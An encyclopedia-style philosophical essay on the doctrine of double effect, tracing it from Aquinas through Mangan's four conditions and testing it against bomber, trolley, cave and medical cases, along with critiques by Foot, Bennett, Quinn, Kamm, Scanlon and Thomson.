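# The Doctrine of Double Effect: Intention, Proportionality and the Charge of Hidden Consequentialism

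## What the doctrine says and where it came from

The doctrine of double effect is an ethical principle about actions that do both good and harm. Under the doctrine, a person may sometimes cause harm as a side effect of pursuing a good end, even where causing the same harm on purpose would be wrong. Catholic theologians developed it, and some philosophers now defend secular versions. It comes up most often in medicine and war, where doctors and soldiers regularly foresee harm that they would rather not cause. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect*, Chief Justice William Rehnquist invoked it in 1997 to justify giving pain relief that might hasten a patient's death, in the US Supreme Court's majority opinion in a case about assisted dying.

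The doctrine depends on what counts as intending a harm. In *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect*, the British philosopher Philippa Foot (1967) defined what people intend as whatever they aim at, either as an end or as a means to that end. Someone who locks up a dangerous person to protect others intends the confinement, however much they dislike it. A harm that the agent expects to cause, but does not aim at in either way, is merely foreseen, or a side effect, even if the agent is certain that it will happen.

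### Aquinas on killing in self-defence

Most accounts trace the doctrine to one article of the *Summa Theologiae* by the thirteenth-century theologian Thomas Aquinas, *Whether it is lawful to kill a man in self-defense*. Aquinas wanted to allow self-defence without contradicting Augustine, an authority who had written that one may not kill a man to avoid being killed by him, unless one is a soldier or holds public office.

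His solution starts from the observation that a single act may have one effect that the agent intends and another that is "beside the intention." A man who fights off an attacker may save his own life and kill the attacker. For Aquinas, what the agent intends fixes what kind of act it is, morally speaking. This man intends to stay alive, which is natural to everything that exists, so his act is not unlawful. (Augustine, on this reading, was condemning only the man who intends to kill.)

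Aquinas then adds that even an act with a good intention may become unlawful "if it be out of proportion to the end." He explains that a man may repel force with moderation, but acts unlawfully if he uses more violence than he needs. On its face, the proportion is between the force and its purpose, not between one life and another, though interpreters disagree about how to read the remark. Aquinas also says that nobody has to give up moderate self-defence to spare the attacker, because people have a greater duty to look after their own lives than the lives of others.

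Private persons still may not intend to kill, even to save themselves. Soldiers and officers of the law may intend to kill for the public good, but they sin if private hatred moves them.

Scholars have long disputed whether this amounts to the modern doctrine, because they disagree about what Aquinas meant by the Latin verb *intendere*. If he used it only for aiming at an ultimate end, he forbade killing for its own sake but let the defender choose the attacker's death as a means. Vicente Alonso, a Jesuit, defended that reading in a 1937 dissertation. Another Jesuit, Joseph Mangan, replied in *An Historical Analysis of the Principle of Double Effect* (1949) that Aquinas elsewhere counts means among the things an agent intends. Mangan added that in the article itself, public officials "intend" to kill, but only for the sake of the common good, which makes the killing a means. This second point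 is hard to answer because it comes from the disputed text. Mangan still conceded that it is not entirely clear that Aquinas stated the doctrine, and the philosopher David Černý describes continuing disputes over what "beside the intention" meant.

### The four conditions

It took theologians about six centuries to get from this article to a general rule. Mangan dates the modern form to a textbook that the French Jesuit Jean-Pierre Gury first published in 1850. Mangan's own wording has since become one of the standard formulations. A person may do something that they foresee will have both a good and a bad effect if four conditions hold at the same time:

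1. The act is not wrong in itself, apart from its effects.
2. The agent aims only at the good effect.
3. The good effect does not come about by means of the bad one.
4. There is "a proportionately grave reason for permitting the evil effect."

Under the doctrine, an act that fails any one of the conditions is impermissible, as the Catholic ethicist Peter Cataldo (2022) stresses in *The Principle of the Double Effect as Preserving Integral Goodness*.

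The first condition excludes acts that are wrong apart from the bad effect, such as theft or adultery. A thief cannot defend the theft by saying that the victim's loss was only a side effect. Anyone applying the doctrine therefore needs a prior view about which acts are wrong in themselves, because the four conditions do not supply one.

The second condition excludes an agent who wants the harm. A doctor who gives a patient the right dose of a risky painkiller, secretly hoping it will be fatal, fails this condition even though the treatment may be medically faultless.

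The third condition, the means condition, rules out harm that the agent takes no pleasure in but needs to achieve the good. Foot describes a judge who can stop a murderous riot only by framing an innocent man and having him executed. The judge may hate doing this, but still intends the execution because it is the means of saving the other lives. Gury's reason for the condition was that someone who reaches the good only through the evil wills the evil. The condition concerns causal order, not the order in time, so a harm can come before the benefit and still be a side effect. Because agents intend the means they choose, the second and third conditions overlap. Mangan accepted this and read the second as a rule about ultimate ends. Even on that reading, the second follows from the third, since if one may not intend an evil even as a means, one certainly may not intend it for its own sake.

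The fourth and last condition is proportionality. In a case from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a doctor treats the pain of kidney stones with a lethal dose of morphine. Giving morphine is not wrong in itself, the doctor aims at relief, and the relief does not come by way of the patient's death, so only the proportionality condition rules the act out. The Catholic manuals offered some guidance on applying this condition. Cataldo lists five factors from them: how bad the effect is, how far it depends on the act, how close it is to the act, how certain it is, and how strong the agent's obligation to prevent it is. But a list of factors does not provide a method for combining them, which leaves the doctrine open to the charge that it contains a hidden consequentialist calculation.

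Mangan's wording of the four conditions also leaves a gap. Suppose a military target is important enough to justify fifty civilian deaths, and a pilot kills fifty when a different approach would have destroyed the same target and killed five. Taken literally, the conditions might permit this. Many versions of the doctrine therefore include a minimisation condition, which requires the agent to look for less harmful options and try to reduce the foreseen harm. Aquinas had already ruled out unnecessary violence, and the *New Catholic Encyclopedia* includes a similar requirement in its second condition, under which agents who could get the good effect without the bad one should do so.

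In 1977 the political theorist Michael Walzer argued that soldiers must do more than avoid aiming at civilians. They must make a positive effort to protect the civilians they endanger, and accept some loss or risk to themselves. His reason was that soldiers under fire are thinking about the enemy, so not aiming at civilians is easy for them and proves little. One of his examples is Frank Richards, a British soldier in the First World War who was clearing cellars in a French village by throwing bombs into them. At one cellar Richards and another man shouted down twice, got no answer, and were about to pull the pins when a young woman called out. She and her family had been hiding there for days. Shouting was dangerous, because German soldiers in the cellar could have come out firing. Walzer thought the traditional conditions needed correcting because they would have let Richards throw without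 a warning.

Walzer did not think soldiers had to take risks that would almost certainly doom the operation. Where the limit lies is still contested. Jeff McMahan's *The Just Distribution of Harm Between Combatants and Noncombatants* considers a doctrine that gives priority to the safety of combatants. McMahan argues that it cannot apply to soldiers fighting for unjust aims. They may not lower their own risks by killing more innocent civilians than their aims require.

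### The standard cases and two misreadings

Philosophers usually test the doctrine on pairs of cases in which the outcome stays the same and only the intention varies.

In the first pair, a terror bomber attacks a city so that its government, fearing more slaughter, will surrender. A tactical bomber attacks a military facility, knowing that some civilians nearby will die. Even if both kill the same number of civilians with the same certainty, defenders of the doctrine condemn the terror bomber but hold that the tactical bomber may be acting permissibly.

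In the second pair of cases, one doctor gives a dying patient a large injection of morphine to hasten death. Another gives the same dose to relieve pain, foreseeing that it will hasten death. The example illustrates the philosophical distinction but is a poor guide to medical practice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a broad consensus among palliative care specialists that opioids, in properly adjusted doses, rarely suppress breathing, and warns that the myth that pain relief hastens death may lead doctors to undertreat pain.

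In the third pair, a runaway trolley is heading for five people who cannot escape. A bystander could push someone onto the track, so that the body stops the trolley, or throw a switch that sends it down a side track, where it will kill one person. Many people think the push is wrong and the switch permissible. The doctrine's explanation is that the push saves the five only because the trolley hits the victim, while the switch would save them even if the side track were empty.

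Under the doctrine, a harm can be wrong even if nobody intends it. Foot gave the example of merchants who, to make money, sold cooking oil they knew to be poisonous. She compared them with imaginary gravediggers who hand out the same oil to drum up business. Only the gravediggers intend the deaths, but both groups are murderers. A supporter of the doctrine can consistently agree, because making a living is not a serious enough reason to poison people. The British philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe, one of the doctrine's best-known modern sympathisers, was just as firm. *The Ethical Relevance of the Intended/Foreseen Distinction According to Anscombe* (Cavanaugh, 2015) quotes her view that the prohibition on murder does not cover every unintended death, along with her warning that such deaths often are murder.

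The other common mistake is to confuse the doctrine with the distinction between doing harm and allowing it. People confuse the two because they often coincide, but Foot's examples show that either can vary without the other.

| | Intended death | Merely foreseen death |
|---|---|---|
| **Doing** | A judge has an innocent man executed to stop a riot | A tram driver steers into one man to avoid hitting five |
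| **Allowing** | Someone lets a beggar starve because researchers need a body | Doctors withhold a scarce drug from one patient and save five with it |

Foot imagines a hospital that can save five patients by manufacturing a certain gas, but the process will release lethal fumes into the room of another patient who can't be moved. That patient's death would be a side effect, and saving five lives looks like a serious reason, so the doctrine seems to permit making the gas. Foot thought that making it would be plainly wrong. She concluded that the duty not to injure people, which is stricter than the duty to help them, explains our judgments better than intention does. A defender of the doctrine can answer that saving five is not a proportionate reason here, but must then explain why it is reason enough for the tram driver.

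### Two versions, and the view that both oppose

The doctrine has a stronger and a weaker version. On the stronger, absolutist version, nobody may ever intend certain harms, whatever the benefit, and killing an innocent person is the usual example. This is the traditional Catholic position. Anscombe argued that anyone who believes in absolute prohibitions needs something like the doctrine to make them workable. As Cavanaugh recounts, she pointed out that people cannot build roads or send ships to sea without predictable deaths, so a ban on knowingly causing any death would forbid both. Such a ban could also condemn someone for obeying it, since a person who refused to murder one innocent man could count as the murderer of others who died because of the refusal. A ban on intending death avoids both problems. This is a good argument for absolutists, but it gives people who doubt that any prohibitions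 are absolute much less reason to accept the doctrine.

On the comparative version of the doctrine, an intended harm needs a stronger justification than the same harm as a side effect, but enough benefit might supply it. McMahan (1994), in *Revising the Doctrine of Double Effect*, describes this as a "stronger presumption" against harming the innocent intentionally. Quinn (1989), in *Actions, intentions, and consequences*, likewise holds that the choices the doctrine counts against are harder to justify but not always forbidden. The secular version that Dana Nelkin and Samuel Rickless defend in *Three Cheers for Double Effect* is also comparative. It includes a kind of minimisation, because it applies only where some harm is necessary to achieve the good and the harm in question is the least serious one available.

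Suppose that destroying a munitions depot is important enough to justify ten civilian deaths as a side effect. An absolutist will refuse to kill ten civilians as a means to the same military gain, even if the gain were a hundred times larger. A defender of the comparative version will also refuse at first, but may accept the killing if the gain becomes large enough. Both must decide what counts as a proportionate reason for a side effect, but the defender of the comparative version must also decide how much stronger the reason has to be to justify an intended harm.

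Neither version forbids every intended harm. Surgeons amputate limbs to save lives, and they certainly intend to remove the limb.

Both versions conflict with consequentialism, the view that whether an act is right depends only on how good its outcome is compared with the alternatives. Anscombe coined the word in 1958, in an attack on the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick, who held that people are no less responsible for the consequences they foresee than for those they intend. If the terror bomber and the tactical bomber bring about equally good outcomes and have equally good alternatives, a consequentialist must judge the two raids alike.

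Defenders of the doctrine and consequentialists agree that consequences matter, since the proportionality condition requires the agent to consider them, but they disagree about whether anything else does. A consequentialist can take intention into account where it affects the probability of a death. Foot noted that in real life the man on the tram track might escape, and the driver would not then get down and kill him, whereas the judge has to make sure that the victim dies. Vindicating the doctrine would require showing that intention matters even when the probabilities are equal. In 1967 Foot did not think that it did, but she was not a consequentialist. She argued that rejecting the doctrine does not commit anyone to letting the size of the evil settle every case.

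## Telling an intended harm from a foreseen one

If a terror bomber's raid and a tactical bomber's raid kill the same number of people, anyone who wants to judge the two pilots differently has to find the difference in what each intends. Foot's definition, in terms of ends and means, doesn't provide a way to tell whether a particular death is part of a particular plan.

Wanting a harm is not enough to make it intended. The legal philosopher Antony Duff (1990), in *Intention, Agency and Criminal Liability*, imagines a teacher who is annoyed with a student, gives her essay the grade it deserves, and is glad that the grade will hurt. The teacher welcomes the hurt but does not give the grade in order to cause it. An intended result also need not be likely. Someone who fires at a distant target may expect to miss and still intend to hit it.

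The means condition has to concern the causal route that the agent has in mind, not the one that actually occurs. Roughley (2007), in *The Double Failure of 'Double Effect'*, describes a pilot who bombs a munitions depot, knowing that children in a nearby school will die. The enemy then surrenders, but only because of the children's deaths, a result the pilot had never planned on. If the condition were about actual causes, the raid would be wrong because the deaths happened to end the war, but might have been permissible if they had achieved nothing. Roughley rightly calls this absurd.

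### Two tests of intention

The philosopher Michael Bratman (1987), in *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason*, treats intentions as parts of plans and identifies them by their role in a person's thinking. In his version of the bomber cases, the terror bomber plans to kill the children in a school in order to terrorise the population. The tactical bomber plans to destroy a munitions plant and knows that the bombing will also kill the children in the school next door.

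An intention gives a person further problems to solve. The terror bomber has decided to kill the children, so he must work out when the school will be full and which bombs will kill them. An intention also rules out conflicting plans. If moving some troops would alarm the enemy into evacuating the school, he has to give up either the troop movement or the raid. An intention also guides conduct. If he learns in mid-flight that the children have moved to another building, he will change course to follow them.

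The tactical bomber does none of this. He doesn't need to know the school's hours, he would welcome the troop movement, and he will still fly on to the plant if the children have moved. Bratman adds that this pilot has worried a lot about the children before deciding that the raid is worth the harm. But weighing a harm is different from planning it, and he never has to work out how to cause the deaths.

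Duff's "test of failure" is quicker to apply. If the action would have failed had an expected effect not occurred, the agent intended that effect; otherwise, it was a side effect. If the school had been empty, the terror bomber's raid would have failed, but the tactical bomber's would have succeeded.

The test rests on Duff's definition, under which people act with the intention of producing a result if they act as they do because they want the result and believe their action might produce it. "Want" is broad enough here to cover even a painful operation that one dreads. "Because" means the person would not have acted this way without that want and belief, and would have switched to a much more efficient method if one had been available.

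The test seems to go wrong when a plan succeeds by luck. Suppose someone posing as a poor widow sends a begging letter, and the recipient sees through it but sends money anyway. The scheme did not fail for lack of deception, yet the sender obviously intended to deceive. Duff responds by applying the test from the agent's point of view at the time of acting. When posting the letter, the sender believed the recipient would send money only if deceived.

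Duff discusses an English case in which Mrs Hyam set fire to Mrs Booth's house to frighten her into leaving town, and two of Mrs Booth's children died. Under the test, Mrs Hyam intended the fire, the danger and the fright, but not the deaths, because her scheme would have worked just as well if everyone had escaped. Duff does not excuse such people, just as Foot did not excuse the oil merchants. He distinguishes what people intend from what they do intentionally, which also includes side effects that gave them a reason not to act. Someone who blows up a prison wall to free friends, certain that the blast will kill the neighbours, kills the neighbours intentionally without intending their deaths. People blur the two in everyday speech, partly because their moral views affect which harms they call intentional.

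Roughley partly agrees with a critic who might object that the tactical bomber chose the deaths along with everything else. Someone who drinks to get drunk, knowing a hangover will follow, chooses both, so "merely foreseen" is too weak a description of the hangover, which the drinker accepts. Still, aiming at something is different from only accepting it. Peet (2022), in *Contrastive Intentions*, suggests that people always intend one thing rather than another. On this view, it might be wrong to say that the bomber intends to kill the children, but acceptable to say that he intends to kill them rather than leave the plant standing.

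The bomber cases themselves are also incomplete because philosophers rarely specify what the pilots believe about how to win the war, as Di Nucci points out in *Strategic Bombing, Causal Beliefs, and Double Effect*. If both think bombing the plant would work, the terror bomber has chosen to kill children unnecessarily, which might explain why he seems worse. If they hold different beliefs, they differ in more than their intentions. Either way, the pair is weaker evidence that intention matters morally, but both tests can still tell the two pilots apart.

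### The closeness problem

The tests give strange results when the harm is very close to the means. In Foot's example, a party of cavers lets a fat man lead the way out, and he gets stuck in the mouth of the cave with the others behind him. Floodwater is rising, and they have a stick of dynamite. In one version his head is inside the cave and he will drown with the rest. In the other his head is outside and rescuers will reach him in time.

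The cavers might use the dynamite and then plead that the man's death was only a side effect: "We didn't want to kill him … only to blow him into small pieces." Foot thought that supporters of the doctrine would rightly reject this plea. But the plea passes the test of failure, because the cavers need the man out of the way, not dead, and would have been delighted if he had survived the blast. Foot asked what criterion of "closeness" could show that they intended his death, but did not supply one.

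Jonathan Bennett, in *Morality and Consequences* (1980), extended the difficulty to the terror bomber. The pilot wants to frighten a government into surrendering, which requires only that the civilians seem dead until the war is over. As Fischer, Ravizza and Copp (1993) put it in *Quinn on Double Effect*, if the victims miraculously came back to life afterwards, nothing in the plan would have gone wrong. Frances Kamm (2004), in *Failures of Just War Theory*, describes standard terror killing as killing noncombatants "in order to produce fear," and fear depends on what people believe has happened, so the point does not rest on a trick of definition.

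The argument generalises:

1. People who cause harm as a means intend only what their plan needs.
2. Plans almost never need the victim's death itself. They need something that comes with it, such as an open cave mouth or a frightened government.
3. So people who kill as a means hardly ever intend to kill.

If this is right, the means condition excludes almost nothing. Even Foot's judge needs only the crowd to believe that the culprit has been hanged. The proportionality condition would then have to decide nearly every case, as critics who see the doctrine as disguised consequentialism would expect. William FitzPatrick (2006), in *The Intend/Foresee Distinction and the Problem of "Closeness"*, describes the charge as one of arbitrariness: a distinction flexible enough to help justify tactical bombing can, with a little cleverness, help justify almost anything.

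Traditional Catholic teaching has the same problem with two operations. It allows a surgeon to remove the cancerous womb of a pregnant woman because it considers the death of the fetus a side effect. It forbids a craniotomy, in which the surgeon crushes the skull of a fetus stuck in the birth canal to save the mother, because it considers that death intended. But the surgeon performing the craniotomy needs only to make the head smaller, not to kill the fetus. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart made this objection before Foot wrote, and she replied that the crushing and the death were "much too close" to separate. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, nobody has yet found a clear solution.

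One quick reply is that the terror bomber makes the civilians seem dead by making them dead, so he does intend their deaths. Pruss (2006), in *Plans and their Accomplishment*, thinks this answers Bennett's original case. It does not answer a variation by David Lewis, which Fischer and colleagues discuss. In Lewis's version, the enemy's leaders are watching from far away, and the sight of bombs exploding over the city convinces them that it has been destroyed. The explosions come an instant before the deaths, so the deaths are too late to be a means to anything. Yet this pilot seems no better than any other terror bomber.

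### Keeping intention narrow

The Catholic philosophers Germain Grisez, John Finnis and Joseph Boyle accept the first premise. They hold that people intend only what belongs to the proposal they adopt when choosing, as they themselves understand it. Any other effect is unintended, however close or certain it is. In a joint 2001 article, the three argued that the death in a craniotomy is a side effect, because the surgeon proposes to make the skull small enough to pass and the death contributes nothing to that. They knew that this departs from the traditional classification.

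The narrow account has a respectable history. Aquinas's account of self-defence requires that the killing be unintended. In an example of McMahan's, someone's only defence against a lethal attacker is to fire a flame-thrower at close range. The attacker will certainly die, but the defender needs only to incapacitate him, so followers of Aquinas can say that the killing is unintended. McMahan finds this description plausible.

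Finnis, Boyle and Grisez strongly condemn the terror bombing of cities, and in a 1987 book they also condemned nuclear deterrence because it involves a readiness to kill innocent people intentionally. They therefore have to say that the terror bomber's proposal includes the civilians' deaths. McMahan sees a dilemma in this. If killing the civilians is the bomber's means of making them seem dead, then killing an attacker looks like the defender's means of incapacitating him. But if the defender does not intend to kill, it seems that the bomber does not either.

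They could reply that a real terror bomber is not thinking of faking anything and sets out to kill because that is how he knows to spread terror. This is probably true of most terror bombers, but a pilot could adopt Bennett's narrower proposal and drop the same bombs. Roughley recalls that Pascal accused the Jesuits of something like this, making almost any act permissible by redirecting the agent's intention. Defenders can fairly say that people do not change their intentions by redescribing them. But the cavers do not need to deceive themselves, because both tests, honestly applied, show that they are not aiming at the man's death.

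Grisez, Finnis and Boyle also hold that accepting a death as a side effect can be gravely unfair to the victim. So even when they surprisingly classify a death as unintended, they can still reach the expected verdict that the act is wrong. But the case against killing the man in the cave then has to rest on fairness rather than on the means condition.

### Adding what is inseparable from the means

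Most defenders of the doctrine would rather deny the first premise and say that people intend certain harms closely connected to their means, even if the plan doesn't strictly need those harms. They then have to explain what makes the connection close enough for a harm to count as intended.

Duff imagines testing a new guillotine on someone called Pat and insisting that the aim was only to decapitate her, not to kill her. He first suggests that a second effect counts as intended along with the first only if the link between them is logical. If one effect entails another, the first cannot occur without the second, so the test of failure covers both. Someone who intends to hide a corpse thereby intends to prevent its burial, because if the corpse were buried, the hiding would have failed. Drinking a bottle of whisky, in contrast, causes a hangover but does not entail one.

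Unfortunately, few deaths follow logically from anything. Roughley notes that crushing a skull does not entail killing, and Duff is unsure even about decapitation. He says it is clearer that someone who intends to decapitate a person intends their death than that decapitation logically entails death. He also considers a man who blows up a plane in mid-air to collect the insurance on its cargo. The explosion causes the passengers' deaths without logically entailing them, but it is hard to believe that the man doesn't intend them.

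Duff therefore loosens the criterion, suggesting that destroying a plane perhaps includes destroying what is in it. Similarly, a pilot who flattens a whole town to destroy one factory might intend the residents' deaths, because he isn't aiming at the factory as distinct from the town. A pilot who aims only at the factory can deny intending their deaths, even if he is sure that some bombs will miss. Duff also suggests that a harm is inseparable from the intended effect if that effect cannot occur without it. He admits that he is uncertain about all this, and that lawyers may have to accept some vagueness and deal with problem cases one by one.

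More worrying for the doctrine, Duff also admits that whether two effects count as distinct is sometimes a moral or legal question, which depends on the kinds of action we think the law should prohibit. A judge may be able to accept this, but the doctrine is supposed to use facts about intention to explain why some killings are worse than others. If we have to decide which killings are worse before we can say what the killer intended, the explanation is circular.

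FitzPatrick tries to avoid this by distinguishing between causing a harm and constituting it. Given what living bodies are, being blown to pieces constitutes a man's death rather than setting off a further process that ends in it, so the cavers cannot intend the one and merely foresee the other. The tactical bomber's explosions only cause the deaths of people near the factory, so those deaths can still be side effects. This distinction handles the cave well and does not depend on a prior moral verdict. It works less well against the case of Lewis's pilot, who needs only an explosion in the sky, because that explosion causes the deaths below but does not constitute them.

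Pruss thinks the trouble comes from focusing on what people intend. In his example, a magnate promises to save a million people from famine if you will go into his private zoo at night and kill the first mammal you see. It turns out to be the zookeeper. You shoot him, and explain that you intended to kill a mammal and that its being human was irrelevant to you. This time the two deaths are the same event, because the mammal is the zookeeper. But people can intend something under one description and not under another, so the excuse has some force.

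Pruss replaces what the agent intends with what the agent accomplishes. In the zookeeper case, the agent planned to kill a certain mammal, and the zookeeper's death fulfilled that plan, so the act is wrong because of that death. Bennett had raised a dilemma for such proposals. If every new description refers to a new event, the terror bomber can claim to have accomplished something other than the deaths. If one event can have several descriptions, the explosion and the killing might be the same event, and the tactical bomber is condemned too. Pruss answers that the explosion causes the deaths, and a cause is never the same event as its effect. This answer avoids condemning the tactical bomber, but it also seems to avoid condemning Lewis's pilot.

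### Quinn's direct agency

The American philosopher Warren Quinn concedes that the terror bomber may not intend anyone's death, and instead revises the doctrine to focus on using people in ways that harm them. He calls agency direct when harm comes to the victims at least partly from the agent's "deliberately involving them in something in order to further his purpose," and their involvement itself serves that purpose. Agency is indirect when the agent intends no such involvement, or when the involvement the agent intends does not contribute to the victims' harm. Quinn holds that harmful direct agency needs a stronger justification than harmful indirect agency because it treats the victims as if they were available for the agent's purposes.

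This solves the original puzzle, because the terror bomber intends the bombs to strike the civilians, whether or not he also intends them to die, while the tactical bomber doesn't intend anything to happen to them. The cavers involve the trapped man by blasting him out of their way. Quinn argued that even Lewis's pilot involves the people of the city, since he deliberately explodes bombs over them.

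Fischer and colleagues adjust Lewis's case once more. Suppose the plane, while turning for its final approach, produces an optical illusion that convinces the enemy's leaders, and the bombs then drop automatically. Unless being the subject of an illusion counts as involvement, this pilot does not involve the civilians in anything that serves his purpose. His agency is indirect, yet he seems just as bad as Lewis's pilot. The case is far-fetched, but it shows that we can generate others by moving the useful event one step further from the victims.

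Fischer and colleagues also compare two ways of saving some valuable books from a bomb in a library. In one, we ask an unsuspecting woman called Mary to carry the bomb away. In the other, we carry it ourselves and leave it on the table where she is working. The bomb kills her in both cases. Only the first is direct agency, but they find both equally hard to justify. The example is weaker evidence than it looks, because killing Mary to save some books is impermissible either way. It therefore can't show whether the difference would matter if the stakes were high enough for one of the acts to be permissible.

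McMahan objects that the definition covers too much. A summons to jury duty deliberately involves someone in another person's purposes and deprives them of some of their liberty, but there is nothing specially wrong with it. Quinn dealt with such cases by counting only acts that would violate the victim's rights whatever the intention. McMahan replies with the case of a man who sends his rich uncle out in a storm to roll up the car windows, hoping for a one-in-a-million lightning strike. The request would be innocent without the hope, so it violates no right, and Quinn cannot explain what difference the hope makes.

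McMahan's own repair keeps intention narrow but ties it to what the agent believes. An act falls under the stronger presumption if the agent intends an effect on a person that is itself bad for them, or that the agent believes is harmful under another description or is enough to cause a significant harm or a high probability of one. This covers the terror bomber and the scheming nephew. To permit jury summonses, McMahan adds that certain factors cancel the significance of intention, including the victim's consent, guilt or duty. Firing the flame-thrower is then permissible because the attacker is guilty, and no longer because his death is a side effect. McMahan is happy with that result, but Aquinas's followers cannot accept it, because they hold that the attacker's guilt does not lift the ban on intending to kill.

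Under Quinn's definition, a soldier who throws himself on a grenade to save his comrades also exercises direct agency, because he deliberately uses his own body to absorb the blast. Defenders of the traditional doctrine say that he intends to shield them and merely foresees his death, which is why his act is not suicide. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites a point by the philosopher Shelly Kagan that makes this description harder to defend. If somebody else had shoved the soldier onto the grenade, we would certainly say that they intended the harm to him as a means of saving the others, yet his body would shield them in the same way.

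Quinn could reply that the soldier violates nobody's rights, and McMahan that he consents. Either answer explains why he may jump and why nobody may push him. But neither depends on his death being a side effect, so the doctrine loses one of its most attractive applications. The appeal to consent also does not help people who believe that suicide is always wrong, because people who kill themselves consent too.

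### Kamm's looped track

In 1985 the American philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson described a trolley case in which the agent clearly relies on the victim being hit. The side track loops round and rejoins the main track on the far side of the five. If the side track were empty, the trolley would go round the loop and kill the five from the other direction. It stops only because it hits the one person there. The doctrine therefore seems to forbid turning the trolley, although it permits this in the ordinary switch case. Thomson thought that an extra stretch of track could not make so much difference. (She later argued that a bystander may not turn the trolley even in the ordinary case.)

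Kamm responded by adding a third category alongside intended effects (ends or means) and side effects. In a 2000 article and her later book *Intricate Ethics*, she argued that people can act because something will happen without acting in order to make it happen. Suppose you want to give a party for fun, but would not do it if you had to clean up alone. You expect your guests to feel indebted and help. You give the party partly because they will feel indebted, but you do not aim to make them feel indebted. Under Kamm's doctrine of triple effect, people may sometimes cause a harm that they must not intend, even if they would not have acted without expecting it to occur.

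Turning the trolley onto the looped track keeps it from hitting the five from the front, but creates a new threat that it will loop around and hit them from behind. Its collision with the one person will remove this second threat. Kamm holds that someone can turn the trolley because it will hit the one person, without turning it in order to hit that person.

Kamm gives a wartime case with the same structure. Bombing a munitions plant will be useful only if the enemy does not rebuild it, and the only reason the enemy will not rebuild it is that the population will be grieving for the children killed in the raid. Kamm thinks that here too the pilot can bomb because of the deaths without aiming at them.

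Duff's test and Bratman's give the same answer about the ordinary bombers but different answers here. If the children survive, the plant will be rebuilt and the raid will have failed, so on Duff's test the pilot intends their deaths. On the same test, someone who turns the trolley intends the death of the person on the loop. On Bratman's test, neither death seems to be intended. A pilot like Kamm's might just turn back on hearing that the children have left the area. He is not committed to hunting for them, as Bratman's terror bomber is, and someone who turns the trolley is not committed to pushing the one person back onto the track if they start to climb clear.

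Critics can answer that sending the trolley round a loop achieves nothing by itself. The five are safe only once it has hit someone, so the collision looks like an ordinary means, though the agent prefers not to think of it as one. Kamm has to deny that rational people always intend the means they rely on, which is a large concession for anyone who accepts the traditional means condition. The dispute matters most to absolutists about killing, because for them whether anyone may turn the trolley depends on it.

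## Whether intention can make an act wrong

If intention has no bearing on what people may do, even a perfect test of intention would not help the doctrine. As with the closeness problem, proportionality would then decide almost every case. That would suit critics such as Peter Singer, who hold that we are responsible for every effect we foresee.

Many philosophers now think that intention does not affect whether an act is permissible. According to McMahan's *Intention, Permissibility, Terrorism, and War* (2009), most moral philosophers thought it did until about forty years earlier. Consequentialists and their near allies led the first attacks on that view, and prominent non-consequentialists joined them later. As an editor of the journal *Ethics* between 2000 and 2007, McMahan read submissions from junior philosophers that dismissed the doctrine in a footnote.

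### Looking inward

The argument that intention cannot make an act wrong is clearest when both bombers drop the same bombs on the same place. In McMahan's version of the example, a children's hospital stands next to a military facility, and one explosion will destroy both. The tactical bomber wants to destroy the facility, while the terror bomber wants to destroy the hospital and bombs the facility only because that will make a big enough explosion.

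Suppose a pilot asks us whether he may drop the bombs, and we don't know what he intends. In a passage that McMahan quotes, Judith Jarvis Thomson thought it would be a "queer performance" to reply that it depends on his intentions. She asked whether anyone could really think that the pilot should decide by "looking inward for the intention with which he would be dropping them."

The American philosopher T. M. Scanlon gives a similar example in his half of *Intention and Permissibility* (Scanlon and Dancy, 2000). A commander describes a planned raid to the Prime Minister and asks whether it would be morally permissible. The Prime Minister might ask what the raid would destroy and how many civilians it would kill, but would hardly answer that it depends on the commander's intention.

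The argument behind both examples goes roughly like this:

1. Whether people may do something depends on the reasons for and against doing it.
2. Those reasons are facts about the act and its circumstances, such as what it will destroy and who will die. The agent's own intention is not one of them.
3. So if an act is permissible with one intention, the same act in the same circumstances is permissible with any other.

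Defenders of the doctrine reject the second premise. Scanlon supports that premise with the everyday case of someone who could make money by breaking a promise. If they ask why they shouldn't, the answer is that they promised, not that they would be aiming at their own profit. We might later criticise them for treating the profit as a good enough reason, but that is a criticism of how they made the decision.

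Scanlon thinks the doctrine appeals to people because they confuse two uses of moral principles, deciding what to do and assessing how someone decided. On his view, the terror bomber's raid is wrong because spreading terror does not justify it, whatever the pilot was thinking. The pilot also reasoned badly, because he thought terror could justify the raid, and people can mistake this fault in his reasoning for what makes the raid wrong.

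Thomson had drawn a simpler distinction between judging an act and judging a person. Her example is a doctor who dislikes a dying patient and relishes giving him the lethal dose of painkiller he wants. This is a serious fault in the doctor, but the patient should not have to wait for a kinder one. Scanlon's narrower distinction is an improvement. He notes Bennett's point that someone who chooses a harm as a means is not obviously a worse person than someone who accepts the same harm as a side effect.

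### Explaining the cases without intention

If the terror bomber's intention does not make his raid wrong, something else must. Foot appealed to the duty not to injure people, which she called a negative duty and thought stricter than the positive duty to help them.

The tram driver will injure somebody whichever way he steers, so he weighs only negative duties and should do the least injury he can. The doctors with the scarce drug weigh only positive duties, so they may save the five. The judge would be injuring one man to help others, and the tram case does not justify that. Foot added that parents may not commit murder to get food for their starving children, although few positive duties are stricter than the duty to feed them.

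Foot also applies her account to blackmail, as when a tyrant threatens to torture five men unless we torture one. She thought we may refuse, because the duty not to torture is stricter than the duty to stop other people from torturing. If only the total harm mattered, we would have to torture the one, and anyone wicked enough could make us do anything by threatening something worse.

Foot has more difficulty with the case of a beggar whom someone lets starve because researchers need a body. Nobody injures him, so his death ought to be on a par with that of the patient who goes without the scarce drug. Foot wrote that we are presumably inclined to see the beggar's case as a breach of a negative duty. But the most obvious reason for seeing it that way is that someone wants him dead, and she was trying to do without facts of that kind.

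Suppose a patient will die without a drug that his hospital has in stock, and if he dies, his organs will save five people. Withholding the drug seems wrong, although it would be permissible if five other patients needed the drug itself. Scanlon explains the difference by arguing that the duty to treat the patient has an exception for others who need the same medicine, but none for others who would gain from the patient's death. He tests an exception by asking whether anyone could reasonably reject a principle that contained it. People could reasonably reject an exception for organs, because it would treat our bodies as a common stock on which everybody has an equal claim. The doctor who withholds the drug therefore breaks the duty to treat, whether or not he has a bad intention.

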